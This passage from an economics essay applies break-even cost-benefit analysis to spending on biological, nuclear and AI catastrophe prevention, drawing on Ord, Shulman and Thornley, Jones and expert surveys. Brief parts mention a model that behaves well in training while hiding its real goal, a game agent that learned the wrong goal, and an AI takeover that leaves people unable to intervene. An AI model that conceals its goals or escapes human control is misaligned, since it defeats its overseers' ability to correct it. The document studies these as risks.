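American agencies already do this kind of calculation when they can't put a number on a benefit. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, back in force since February 2025 according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, tells them to consider it, and calls it "threshold analysis". Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's review of regulations under President Obama, calls it break-even analysis and recommends it in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) for cases where quantification is impossible.

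Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts an example in which a project has benefits of $60 million and quantifiable costs of $55 million. The project's benefits therefore outweigh its costs as long as any unquantified harm is less than $5 million. Officials only have to judge whether the harm is more or less than that amount.

Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, argues that breakeven analysis is most useful when an agency can identify a lower or upper bound. Where it has none, he suggests comparing the unknown benefit with benefits that agencies have already priced, such as the value of a statistical life, according to *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a reply to his 2014 paper. Such a comparison helps an agency value an unusual benefit, but it doesn't help much with the unknown here, which is the probability of an unprecedented event.

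Break-even analysis can also count against spending. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart asked how many attacks the extra American counter-terrorism spending since 2001 would have to prevent each year to justify its cost, and concluded that the number was implausibly high.

Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis is similar, but it stops at the first formula, which amounts to assuming that the spending would remove the whole risk. Parson objects that the resulting ratio leaves out what more money would achieve. Dividing the ratio by the relative reduction in risk deals with this objection, but someone still has to estimate that reduction.

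Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes break-even analysis unless it draws attention and resources away from measuring the benefits. His worry applies to catastrophes too, because an official who learns that rough estimates are good enough may see no reason to fund better ones, even though rough estimates are not good enough for one part of Shulman and Thornley's package.

### Splitting the package by danger

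A government could buy some parts of the package without the others, and their prices differ enormously. A single threshold for the whole package doesn't reflect this, so here is what each part would have to achieve by itself, using Ord's estimates for the baseline.

| Part | Cost | Baseline per decade | Break-even reduction, cautious inputs | Fraction of the baseline, cautious inputs | Fraction of the baseline, central inputs |
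|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | $299.6 billion | 0.30% | 0.046pp | 15% | 6% |
| Nuclear | $10 billion | 0.51% | 0.0015pp | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| AI | $10 billion | 1.05% | 0.0015pp | 0.15% | 0.06% |

Of the three risks, nuclear and AI are the two for which a rough estimate is good enough. If the AI measures removed a tenth of the risk, they would pay for themselves on the cautious inputs as long as the risk was above about 0.15% a century, a sixty-fifth of Ord's figure. If they removed only a hundredth, the risk would still need to be only 1.5% a century. For nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley's minimum of 1% a century is high enough, because the measures would have to remove only 1.5% of that risk.

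Some estimates are low enough to overturn this conclusion. At James Fodor's estimate of 0.05% a century for unaligned AI, the AI measures would have to remove about 30% of the risk to pay for themselves. The $10 billion figures are also rough ceilings rather than budgets, but if AI safety cost ten times as much, the measures would still need to remove only 1.5% of the AI risk Ord estimates.

The biological part is much more sensitive to a lower risk estimate, because it has by far the highest cost and the smallest of the three baseline risks. The measures would have to remove 15% of the risk, which is a lot. Ord's 3% is for existential catastrophe, so the chance of 5 billion deaths should be higher, and if it were twice as high, the measures would have to remove only about 7%. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures for past attacks and wars imply a lower risk, of 0.02% a decade. That is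 less than half of the cut that the cautious inputs require, so the measures could not pay for themselves by preventing global catastrophes even if they eliminated the risk. On the central inputs, they would have to remove nearly all of it.

So even with an overall benefit-cost ratio of 1.6, a large part of the spending could cost more than it is worth, if two small parts are worth far more than they cost. A government can fund the parts separately, for example by paying for AI safety research but not for a network to monitor wastewater.

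### What COVID-19 adds to the biological case

Shulman and Thornley make a separate case for the biological measures, the expensive part, based on the $16 trillion that another COVID-19 would cost the United States. At about $30 billion a year, these measures break even if they cut the annual risk of such a pandemic by 0.19 percentage points, which is 19% of the risk if there is one such pandemic a century. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 20% "seems easily achievable".

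The required cut depends on how often such pandemics occur. The measures would have to prevent about 24% of them at Marani and colleagues' corrected rate of once in 129 years, but only 6–9% at Madhav and colleagues' rate of 2–3% a year. The estimated loss also assumed only about half as many American deaths as have since been confirmed. Adding the missing deaths at $7 million each raises the loss to about $20 trillion and lowers the required cut from 19% to 15%.

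This argument is less cautious than Shulman and Thornley's main calculation, however, because it compares each year's cost with the same year's benefit. Their main calculation assumes that the government pays everything at the start and waits ten years for the benefit. Under that assumption, the measures would have to prevent 37% of COVID-like pandemics, not 19%. The yearly comparison is more realistic, since agencies would spend most of the money year by year and vaccines can help before the decade is over.

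The two benefits can also be added together, because a prototype vaccine or a detection network could help against both kinds of pandemic. If the measures removed the same fraction of Ord's engineered-pandemic risk and of a once-a-century COVID risk, they would break even by removing about 11% of each, even with the harsh timing and the original $16 trillion. The threshold is 15% for the catastrophe alone and 37% for COVID alone. The combined 11% is probably the fairest single threshold for the biological part. Most of the benefit still comes from Ord's estimate, however, so the case avoids relying on speculative forecasts only if the measures can remove 37% of the COVID risk.

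### A published break-even for pandemic prevention

Dobson, Pimm and colleagues did a similar calculation in *Ecology and economics for pandemic prevention* (2020), for measures meant to stop viruses passing from animals to people. Their programme would halve deforestation in the tropics, monitor the wildlife trade, end the trade in wild meat in China, and detect outbreaks sooner. They made no attempt to predict how many pandemics it would prevent. Instead they solved

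cost = cut in annual probability × damage

In the case they considered most likely, the programme costs $30.7 billion a year, and a pandemic occurs once every hundred years on average and does $11.5 trillion of damage worldwide. The programme breaks even if it cuts the annual probability of a pandemic from 1% to 0.733%, a relative reduction of 26.7%. With other combinations of cost, damage and frequency, the required reduction ranged from 11.8% to 75.7%, and only one combination needed more than 50%.

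Stuart Pimm told reporters that the measures would be cost-effective even if they made pandemics less likely "by a smidgen", according to Science News' *To prevent the next pandemic*. But the reduction needed to break even is 27%, which is much larger than that suggests, and Pimm conceded that it is hard to determine how far the measures would reduce the risk. The analysis establishes what success would cost, but not whether the programme would succeed.

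Most of the programme's cost, like that of Shulman and Thornley's package, comes from a single item, in this case ending China's wild meat trade at $19.4 billion a year. The rest of the programme would need to prevent only about 10% of pandemics to break even. Whether that is easier to achieve depends on how much of the pandemic risk comes from the trade.

The $11.5 trillion damage figure counts too few deaths and values each one too highly for most countries. It includes $5.9 trillion for about 590,000 deaths, the world toll forecast for late July 2020, at $10 million each. The World Health Organization's estimates suggest 11 million or more direct deaths in 2020 and 2021, which would lower the required reduction to under 3%. But $10 million is close to the value of a statistical life in the United States, and people in most countries can't pay that much for safety. If that value is divided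 by seven, in line with the ratio of world to American output per person, the required reduction with the higher death toll is about 14%.

*The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* (Bernstein, Ando and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that a smaller reduction in risk would justify the cost of prevention. It estimated that three preventive measures would cost less than a twentieth of the value of the lives lost each year to newly emerging animal viruses, so preventing 5% of those deaths would be enough. It counted deaths from all such viruses, whereas the 2020 paper had considered only pandemics like COVID-19.

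In his economics thesis, *Existential Risk and Pandemic Preparedness Spending*, Houlden (2021) added a chance of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 that a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 leads to existential catastrophe. Including this chance could lower the required reduction by up to half, but the result depended heavily on the chance he chose and the weight he gave to future generations. He called the exercise a numerical experiment, and it gives little support to a case that counts only people now alive.

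### When the catastrophe kills fewer people

The risk reduction needed to break even is inversely proportional to the share of people killed. If the event kills 10% of Americans instead of 5/9, the threshold rises from 0.061 to 0.34 percentage points. A package that removes a tenth of the risk would then break even only if the baseline risk were at least 3.4% a decade, or 29% a century, compared with 1.4% and 13% on the central inputs.

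This matters because several of the best-known forecasts use the 10% definition. If the risk is spread evenly to 2100, the tournament's forecasts for such a catastrophe from any cause come to about 1.2% a decade from the superforecasters and 2.8% from the experts. Both are below the 3.4% threshold that the cautious inputs give. With the central inputs, the experts' figure is above the threshold and the superforecasters' is slightly below it. Comparing either forecast with the 0.61% threshold would wrongly put the risk well above the level needed, because that threshold is based on a different definition of catastrophe.

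The test is too strict in one respect. The forecasters were asked about the death of *at least* a tenth of humanity, so the average death toll in those cases must be higher. If it were 25% of humanity, the cautious threshold would be about 1.4% a decade. The experts' figure is above that, and the superforecasters' is again slightly below it.

A higher assumed death toll lowers the break-even risk reduction much less, because the toll cannot exceed the world's population. For human extinction, the break-even reduction is 0.034 percentage points, a little over half the figure for 5 billion deaths. A calculation that counts only people now alive therefore gives extinction less than twice the weight of a catastrophe that four in nine people survive.

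### Averaging over people who disagree

An official who can't decide between a high estimate and a low one doesn't have to pick. The benefit of a measure is proportional to the cut in risk, so if the measure removes the same fraction of the risk whichever estimate is right, its expected benefit depends only on the average of the estimates, weighted by how credible each one is. With a high estimate *H*, a low estimate *L* and a break-even baseline *B*, the high estimate needs a weight of at least

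(*B* − *L*) ÷ (*H* − *L*)

Suppose the high estimate, *H*, is Shulman and Thornley's 1.85% a decade, the low estimate, *L*, is 0.1%, and the package removes a tenth of the risk. The package is then worth buying if the high estimate gets a weight of at least 29% on the cautious inputs, or 8% on the central ones. So someone who thinks 1.85% is probably far too high may still have reason to buy it.

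The AI measures alone can be worth their cost with much less weight on Ord's estimate. On the cautious inputs, if they remove a tenth of the risk, a 1.5% chance that his estimate is right is enough to justify them, even if the risk is otherwise zero. If they remove only a hundredth, the chance has to be about 15%.

Whether the risk is high enough to justify the measures can depend on how differing estimates are averaged. If two equally credible advisers put the risk over a decade at 1.85% and at 1 in a million, the ordinary average is 0.93%, which is above the cautious threshold. The geometric mean is 0.014%, which is far below even the central one. Samotsvety's forecasters combined their answers using a form of geometric averaging, which may be a good way to summarise a group. But if an official gives each adviser an even chance of being right, the expected benefit follows from the ordinary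 average.

If people who see more danger also expect the measures to do less about it, averaging their risk and reduction estimates separately overstates the cut in risk they expect. Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 3.6% and thinks the package would remove 2% of it, and another puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks it would remove 18%. Multiplying their average risk of 1.85% by their average reduction of 10% gives a cut of 0.185pp. But the advisers expect cuts of 0.072pp and 0.018pp, which average 0.045pp, below the cautious threshold. The official therefore has to average the cuts each adviser expects.

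More seriously, one extreme claim can decide the result. Giving 1% weight to someone who is certain of catastrophe this decade adds a percentage point to the average, which is enough to justify the package whatever everyone else estimates. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

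The philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends a related principle in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He accepts the same objection, that the principle could seem to prohibit almost anything, and replies that decision makers have to look at the expertise of the people raising the alarm. For AI, he adds, those people include leading scientists, and the probabilities they give are far from tiny. This is a reasonable way to set the weights, but it depends on a judgement about who counts as an expert, and estimates of AI risk vary a great deal from group to group.

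Price's example of the space shuttle *Challenger* also shows why averaging estimates can be worthwhile. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Someone who gave the engineers only a 10% chance of being right should have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure.

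For AI, Price suggests a rough standard taken from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. This is far below any threshold in the tables, but it is his standard for taking a risk seriously, not for spending $400 billion on it. Investigating a risk costs much less, so the threshold for doing so should be lower. By the same formula and cautious inputs, a $10 million study would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by about 1 in 65 million.

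### When the argument is less certain than the estimate

A very low estimate has a limit of its own. Toby Ord worked this out with two colleagues long before *The Precipice*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

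P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The second term of the formula is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be far more likely that the report was mistaken than that a one-in-a-billion accident had occurred.

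Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in an estimate close to zero is more likely to mean the risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. Correcting for possible flaws could double an estimate of 0.001%, but it hardly affects larger estimates. It might turn 10% into 10.001%.

They distinguish errors in an argument's background theory, in the model built from that theory, and in the calculation. Even calculations go wrong quite often. Hospital studies suggest that about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Pandemic research has had both small and large errors. Houlden recalculated Dobson and colleagues' results and got 43.52% where they had printed 45.52%, which makes no practical difference. The correction to Marani and colleagues'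 paper more than halved the estimated frequency of pandemics like COVID-19.

The same correction applies to Grilo's tiny estimate for extinction through nuclear war, but by itself it doesn't bring the risk up to the whole package's threshold of 0.61% a decade. If an official thought the argument for that estimate had a 1% chance of being flawed, they would have to put the risk given a flaw at 61% a decade to reach the threshold. With a 10% chance of a flaw, they would have to put it at about 6%, several times Shulman and Thornley's own baseline.

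The point is stronger for the $10 billion parts. If the AI measures would remove a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 0.015% a decade, and a 1% chance that a reassuring argument is wrong is enough to reach it if the risk in that case is 1.5%. A second, independent argument can shrink this allowance because, as Ord and colleagues note, both are less likely to be flawed than one alone. If each had a 1% chance of failure, the chance that both fail would be 1 in 10,000. Even if catastrophe were certain in that case, it would add only 0.01% to the risk, which is below the threshold, so the AI measures would no longer pay on that ground alone.

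## How much the measures reduce the risk

A measure that removes 1% of a 2% risk cuts it by 0.02 percentage points. One that removes a fifth of a 0.2% risk cuts it by 0.04 points, which is twice the reduction for the same price, even though the initial risk is a tenth as large. Cost-benefit analysis therefore needs an estimate of how much the measures would reduce the risk, and forecasters have given this much less attention than the size of the risk.

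### One world in a thousand

Shulman and Thornley write that they don't have room to defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points in full. They rely instead on their thought experiment, in which the measures must prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 world in 1,000, and they call this requirement "a low bar".

To prevent catastrophe in one world out of 1,000, the measures must cut the risk by about 5.4%, a larger effect than "one in 1,000" suggests. At the paper's baseline risk of 1.85%, about 981 of the 1,000 worlds get through the decade safely whatever the government does, so the measures can help only in the other 18 or 19.

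Whether the measures could reduce the risk enough is easier to judge if the risk is split by cause. In 10,000 worlds, Ord's estimates imply about 105 AI catastrophes, 51 nuclear wars and 30 engineered pandemics, and the measures have to prevent ten of these disasters. If only the pandemic measures worked, they would have to prevent a third of the pandemics, while the AI measures alone would have to prevent just under a tenth of the AI catastrophes. Preventing 5% of the AI catastrophes, 5% of the wars and 10% of the pandemics would also be enough. None of these figures is absurd, but the thought experiment provides no evidence for any of them.

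Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of 0.5pp is a much stronger claim. It means that the measures would prevent 50 disasters in 10,000 worlds, which is more than the total of 30 engineered pandemics. Even if we double the number of pandemics to allow for those from which humanity would recover, the measures would have to remove nearly a quarter of the combined risk.

The figure must also subtract any risk the measures add. If a measure prevents a war in two worlds and provokes one in another, the net effect is one fewer world with a war. Delays also raise the reduction needed in later years. If the package took three years to have any effect, it would have to remove almost 8% of the risk in the remaining seven years to lower the total risk by 0.1 percentage points.

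Nobody can observe the same decade without the measures, so evidence of their effect has to come from smaller events. An analyst would want to know how well a measure worked when governments used it and how often it was ready in time, and would need a reason to expect the same result in a disaster thousands of times larger. In the 2024 nuclear survey, experts forecast the effect of policies, and in the 2025 biological study they forecast the effect of safeguards, but those forecasts are judgements, like most of the baseline estimates.

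### What outbreak measures have achieved

The best evidence is about infectious diseases. In 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic, researchers ran a randomised trial of ring vaccination, in which health workers vaccinate the people around each patient. The review *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness* reports no confirmed cases among vaccinated people ten days or more after vaccination, giving an estimated efficacy of 100% (95% confidence interval 74.7% to 100%). It took less than a year to get from the first small trials to this result.

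Even an excellent vaccine can't prevent every death in an outbreak, because some people fall ill before it reaches them. Researchers at the Burnet Institute in Australia, working with Gavi, an alliance that supports vaccination in poorer countries, estimated the effect of emergency vaccination in 210 outbreaks of cholera, Ebola, measles, meningitis and yellow fever between 2000 and 2023. It cut deaths by nearly 60% on average, according to ReliefWeb (2025), but the effect varied widely between diseases. Gavi's *Emergency vaccinations cut outbreak deaths by nearly 60%, study finds* gives reductions of 52% for measles, 36% for cholera and 28% for meningitis.

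These effects are modelled, unlike the trial result. Nobody could observe the same outbreaks without vaccination, so the researchers simulated individual people and how they infect one another. EMJ's *Outbreak Vaccination Averted 327,000 Deaths Since 2000* calls this an agent-based approach. Gavi, which supports the programmes, also had an interest in the result.

The researchers found that the speed of the response mattered most, and health services are often slow. Delport, Muellenmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times for outbreaks*, use a benchmark that allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and another seven to begin the response. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* applied a stricter standard to 83 outbreaks in Africa in 2024. Health services detected only 40% of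 them in under three days, and began responding to 59% within two days. Better detection could therefore achieve a lot. But these were mostly outbreaks of familiar diseases, and a government that assumes its new detection network will always work on time is likely to overestimate the benefit.

*Impact of the 100 Days Mission for Vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to estimate that having a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days, about a third of the time it actually took, could have prevented 8.33 million deaths and saved $14.35 trillion. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which set the 100-day goal, commissioned the research, according to CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*.

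This estimate assumes that a vaccine is ready in 100 days. To estimate the effect of the spending, an analyst must multiply it by the chance that the spending produces such a vaccine. If that chance were 30%, the expected saving would be 2.5 million lives. A saving that large makes Shulman and Thornley's 20% cut in the risk of a COVID-like pandemic believable, provided that the cut counts deaths avoided during a pandemic as well as pandemics prevented. Their claim that it "seems easily achievable" is harder to accept, given how often health services respond late to measles.

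The effects of the measures also depend on one another. *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies* (2025) compares trying to stop a disease from spreading before a vaccine arrives with only slowing its spread. Stopping it is cheaper only if the vaccine comes soon enough. In the model, the vaccine must come sooner if officials take longer to detect outbreaks that start at the border, or if testing and tracing work less well. Faster detection therefore gives vaccine developers more time, and a faster vaccine makes detection more useful. A government that funds only one may get less than half the benefit of funding both.

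It is uncertain how much of this would apply to an engineered pandemic that could kill billions. The Ebola trial and the 210 outbreaks involved known diseases that already had a vaccine or a promising candidate. A prototype vaccine for a family of viruses might not work against a modified member of that family, and an attacker could choose a pathogen that the prototypes don't cover.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the network detects the pathogen early enough, a 50% chance that a suitable vaccine or enough protective equipment is then available, and a 60% chance that this prevents the catastrophe. Together, these give a 15% chance of preventing the catastrophe. That is about the share of the risk that the biological measures must remove to break even on the cautious inputs if they prevent only global catastrophes. Each figure is conceivable, but if all three were a third lower, the overall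 chance would be about 4%.

Some measures would also reduce deaths without preventing the catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley count the benefit of turning an outcome with at least 5 billion deaths into one with very few. A vaccine that cut a pandemic's death toll from 6 billion to 3 billion would bring it below their threshold, but would save only about half as many lives as preventing the pandemic.

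### Nuclear measures that might backfire

In *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, James Scouras argues that analysts often don't know whether a proposed nuclear measure would raise or lower the risk. His main example is cutting arsenals. With fewer warheads, a war would probably kill fewer people, but leaders might fear it less and take more chances.

A cut in arsenals that reduced the deaths in a war by 30% would save lives on average unless it made war at least 43% more likely, but nobody can measure how much more likely war would become. If a global catastrophe is defined as at least 5 billion deaths, the effect on risk also depends on the size of the cut. A cut deep enough to rule out a nuclear winter could reduce the chance of such a catastrophe even if it made smaller nuclear wars much more common.

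Scouras is similarly unsure how much the balance between arsenals matters. In an analysis of past nuclear crises, he and a colleague estimated that the side with the smaller arsenal was less likely to get its way. But there have been few crises, and the estimates for both sides were very uncertain. He treats the result as a reason to avoid falling behind, but accepts that the United States might be safe even after deep cuts to its own arsenal.

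Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons seems to reduce the risk more clearly, because fewer nuclear states means fewer ways for a war to start. Most security specialists hold that view, but the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that more nuclear states would make the world safer. Scouras thinks British and French weapons help to deter Russia, because its leaders have to consider what Britain and France, as well as the United States, might decide. But he also warns that new nuclear states have little experience of managing crises, and that established ones may threaten to attack them before their weapons are ready.

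None of this shows that nuclear weapons keep the peace. Scouras criticises a graph in the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that appears to show they reduced deaths in war. After he and his colleagues corrected its errors, the decades since 1945 looked much like other quiet periods that followed major wars. He recommends slow, measured reductions in American nuclear forces that keep them level with those of the largest adversary.

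The objection applies only partly to Shulman and Thornley's list, which contains no deep cuts in arsenals. More inspectors seem unlikely to start a war. Taking missiles off hair-trigger alert is more disputed, and Scouras includes reducing dependence on rapid launch among the ideas whose effects are uncertain. Shulman and Thornley accept that experts disagree here, and the only broad agreement they claim is that the risk deserves more investigation and funding. That agreement is a reason to fund research, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how much the measures reduce the risk.

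A measure can pass a cost-benefit test even if it might raise the risk. On the cautious inputs, the nuclear measures break even if they remove about 0.3% of Ord's nuclear risk. If they would either lower the risk by 10% or raise it by 10%, they would need only a 51.5% chance of lowering it to break even. But no analyst can reliably tell a 51.5% chance from a 48.5% chance, and at 48.5% the measures would raise the expected risk by about 0.3%. The low threshold is therefore useful only for measures that are clearly more likely to help than to harm.

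Crisis hotlines probably belong in that group, and the median expert in the 2024 nuclear survey expected a secure network to cut the risk by a quarter. However, nobody can run a trial like the Ebola one on a hotline. If two leaders talk during a crisis that ends peacefully, it might have ended peacefully anyway. Agreeing to a hotline is also easier than making it work. The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to reopen communication between their armed forces, but made slow progress over the following months.

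### What AI experts expect from safeguards

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, asked experts how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm with and without extra safeguards. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

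The researchers covered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, weapons, and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

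With pragmatic mitigation, the number of risks with an average probability of catastrophe above 10% fell from 18 to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. The table gives some of the larger risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation | Share of the risk removed |
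|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | About 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | About 39% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% | About 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | About 58% |

If safeguards removed 40% of Ord's AI risk, they would cut the risk of global catastrophe per decade by about 0.4 percentage points, four times the reduction Shulman and Thornley need from their whole package. But the study's figures can't be used in their calculation, mainly because it counted any event with more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, a threshold 5,000 times lower than their 5 billion.

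A harm could qualify without any deaths, because a financial loss of $100 billion also counted, as did extreme harm in eight other areas, such as privacy and democratic norms. At $7 million per life, $100 billion is equivalent to about 14,000 deaths, while a million deaths are equivalent to $7 trillion. The same label therefore covers harms that differ in value by a factor of 70, and the answers don't show which of them an expert had in mind. The Delphi study notes that when forecasters in tournaments considered only disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people, their estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Cutting those risks by 45% would lower them by between 0.005 and 0.16 percentage points.

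The probabilities can't be combined into an overall risk either. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The researchers warn against this kind of inference because they didn't ask about the combined risk and catastrophes from different causes are probably correlated.

The researchers kept their description of the mitigation scenario short, and they acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies. They did not specify a cost or ask which measures would work. The scenario assumes that the efforts are cost-effective, so the answers can't show that they would be. Some experts may also have lowered their estimates simply because the second question mentioned efforts to reduce the risk.

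If even a hundredth of the 40% reduction carried over to the AI measures, they would remove 0.4% of the risk, and on the cautious inputs they have to remove only about 0.15% of Ord's AI risk to break even. But Shulman and Thornley propose spending on research and governance, which is only part of what companies and governments might do. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. Research reduces the risk only if those developers use it, and a developer that slows down to be careful can lose ground to its competitors.

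Past spending is little help in judging what the research would achieve. Shulman and Thornley's ceiling of $10 billion is 500 times the $20 million in American government grants for AI safety that they mention as a promising step. Researchers can at least test their methods on small failures, such as one that Shulman and Thornley describe. A model learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the model kept heading right, so it had never been aiming for the coin. A good safety method should catch errors like this. But Shulman and Thornley also argue that a much more capable system could have reason to behave well in training and hide its real goal. A method's success on video games would be weak evidence that it works on such a system.

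## Decisions that need more than a threshold

A government can use a break-even calculation to judge whether a measure with a fixed price is worth buying. The calculation doesn't show how much to spend, because a programme can be worth its total cost even if the last half of the money achieves almost nothing. It also helps little when the choice itself creates the danger, as with developing advanced AI.

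### How large the budget should be

To set a budget, an analyst has to find the point where one more dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, does this for AI. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction, which arrives after about ten years. If *s* is the share of income they spend on safety, the best budget satisfies

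*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = elasticity × remaining risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the budget should be a little under 1.8% of income.

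This is only a rough guide, because the elasticity and the remaining risk both change as spending rises. For the full calculation, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% without spending and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and spending a second year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that was left. He gives no weight to future generations. The table shows how his answer changes when he varies one input at a time.

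| Change to the inputs | Best budget, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |

More effective spending can raise the best budget, but it can also lower it, because very effective spending soon leaves little risk to remove. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, the figure Leigh quotes, but in a third of the simulations it was zero.

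These budgets are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life, which is 180 years of consumption. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years' income. In his model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only 0.6 years' income, so the cost is more than two and a half times the benefit.

The March 2025 version of the paper seems to calculate the fall in risk from ten years of spending but the cost from only one year of lost consumption. If the model counts all ten years of lost consumption, every budget in the table falls to zero. With Jones's other baseline inputs, the best budget is then zero until the risk reaches about 2.4%. It is 1% of GDP at a risk of about 2.6%, 8.3% at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%.

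The zeros come from Jones's assumption that spending reduces risk very little. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety is about 0.036% of a year's American GDP, and at Jones's rate it would remove about 0.012% of the risk. To break even, it would have to remove between 0.06% and 0.15% of the risk Ord estimates. If it removed 0.1%, it would be about eight times as effective as Jones assumes. That is plausible, because in his model the first billion dollars works about as well as the hundredth, whereas a real government could start with the cheapest and most promising research. Some spending could then pay for itself even if the risk were much lower, but that wouldn't justify spending 15.8% of GDP.

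A rough probability is much less useful for setting a budget than for passing a threshold. With the cost corrected, the best budget rises from nothing to almost a sixth of GDP as the risk goes from 2.4% to 10%, and the medians from the surveys of AI researchers, 5% and 10%, both lie in that range. (Neither median is for extinction alone within about ten years, so the fit with the model is rough.)

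Chevalier (2025), commenting on the paper in *Existential AI risk*, says its case for significant investment "seems incontrovertible". Jones (2025) still concludes in the book chapter version that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. The corrected arithmetic supports this only for people who think that the risk is well above his 1% baseline or that safety spending works much better than he assumes.

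Chevalier also points out that Jones doesn't say who would spend the money, and suggests that national governments each pay in proportion to their GDP. Governments would still have to agree on this, because each would benefit from the others' spending whether or not it paid its share.

### Whether to take the risk at all

Jones's budget model assumes that companies will develop advanced AI whatever happens. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when people should continue that development and when they should stop. Suppose that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time chance of killing everyone. If *W*₀ is people's expected lifetime welfare without AI, *W*₁ is their welfare with AI if they survive, and death counts as zero, the gamble is worth taking when the chance of extinction is below

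1 − *W*₀ ÷ *W*₁

How much risk of an AI catastrophe is acceptable depends on what AI would give people. Extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, so even very fast growth may raise their welfare only slightly. If it raised welfare by 1%, the highest acceptable risk would be about 1%. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. Someone with 40 good years left, who would gain another 20 from medical advances, should accept a risk of up to a third if later years count as much as earlier ones. Jones finds that people may accept quite large risks if AI also lowers mortality.

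Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply the same comparison to an AI takeover, in which AI systems make all the important decisions and people can no longer intervene. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and could grow by 30% a year with one, because slow human decisions no longer limit growth. But a takeover by misaligned AI might kill everyone at once. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

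The planner's answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total welfare has an upper limit.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
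| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

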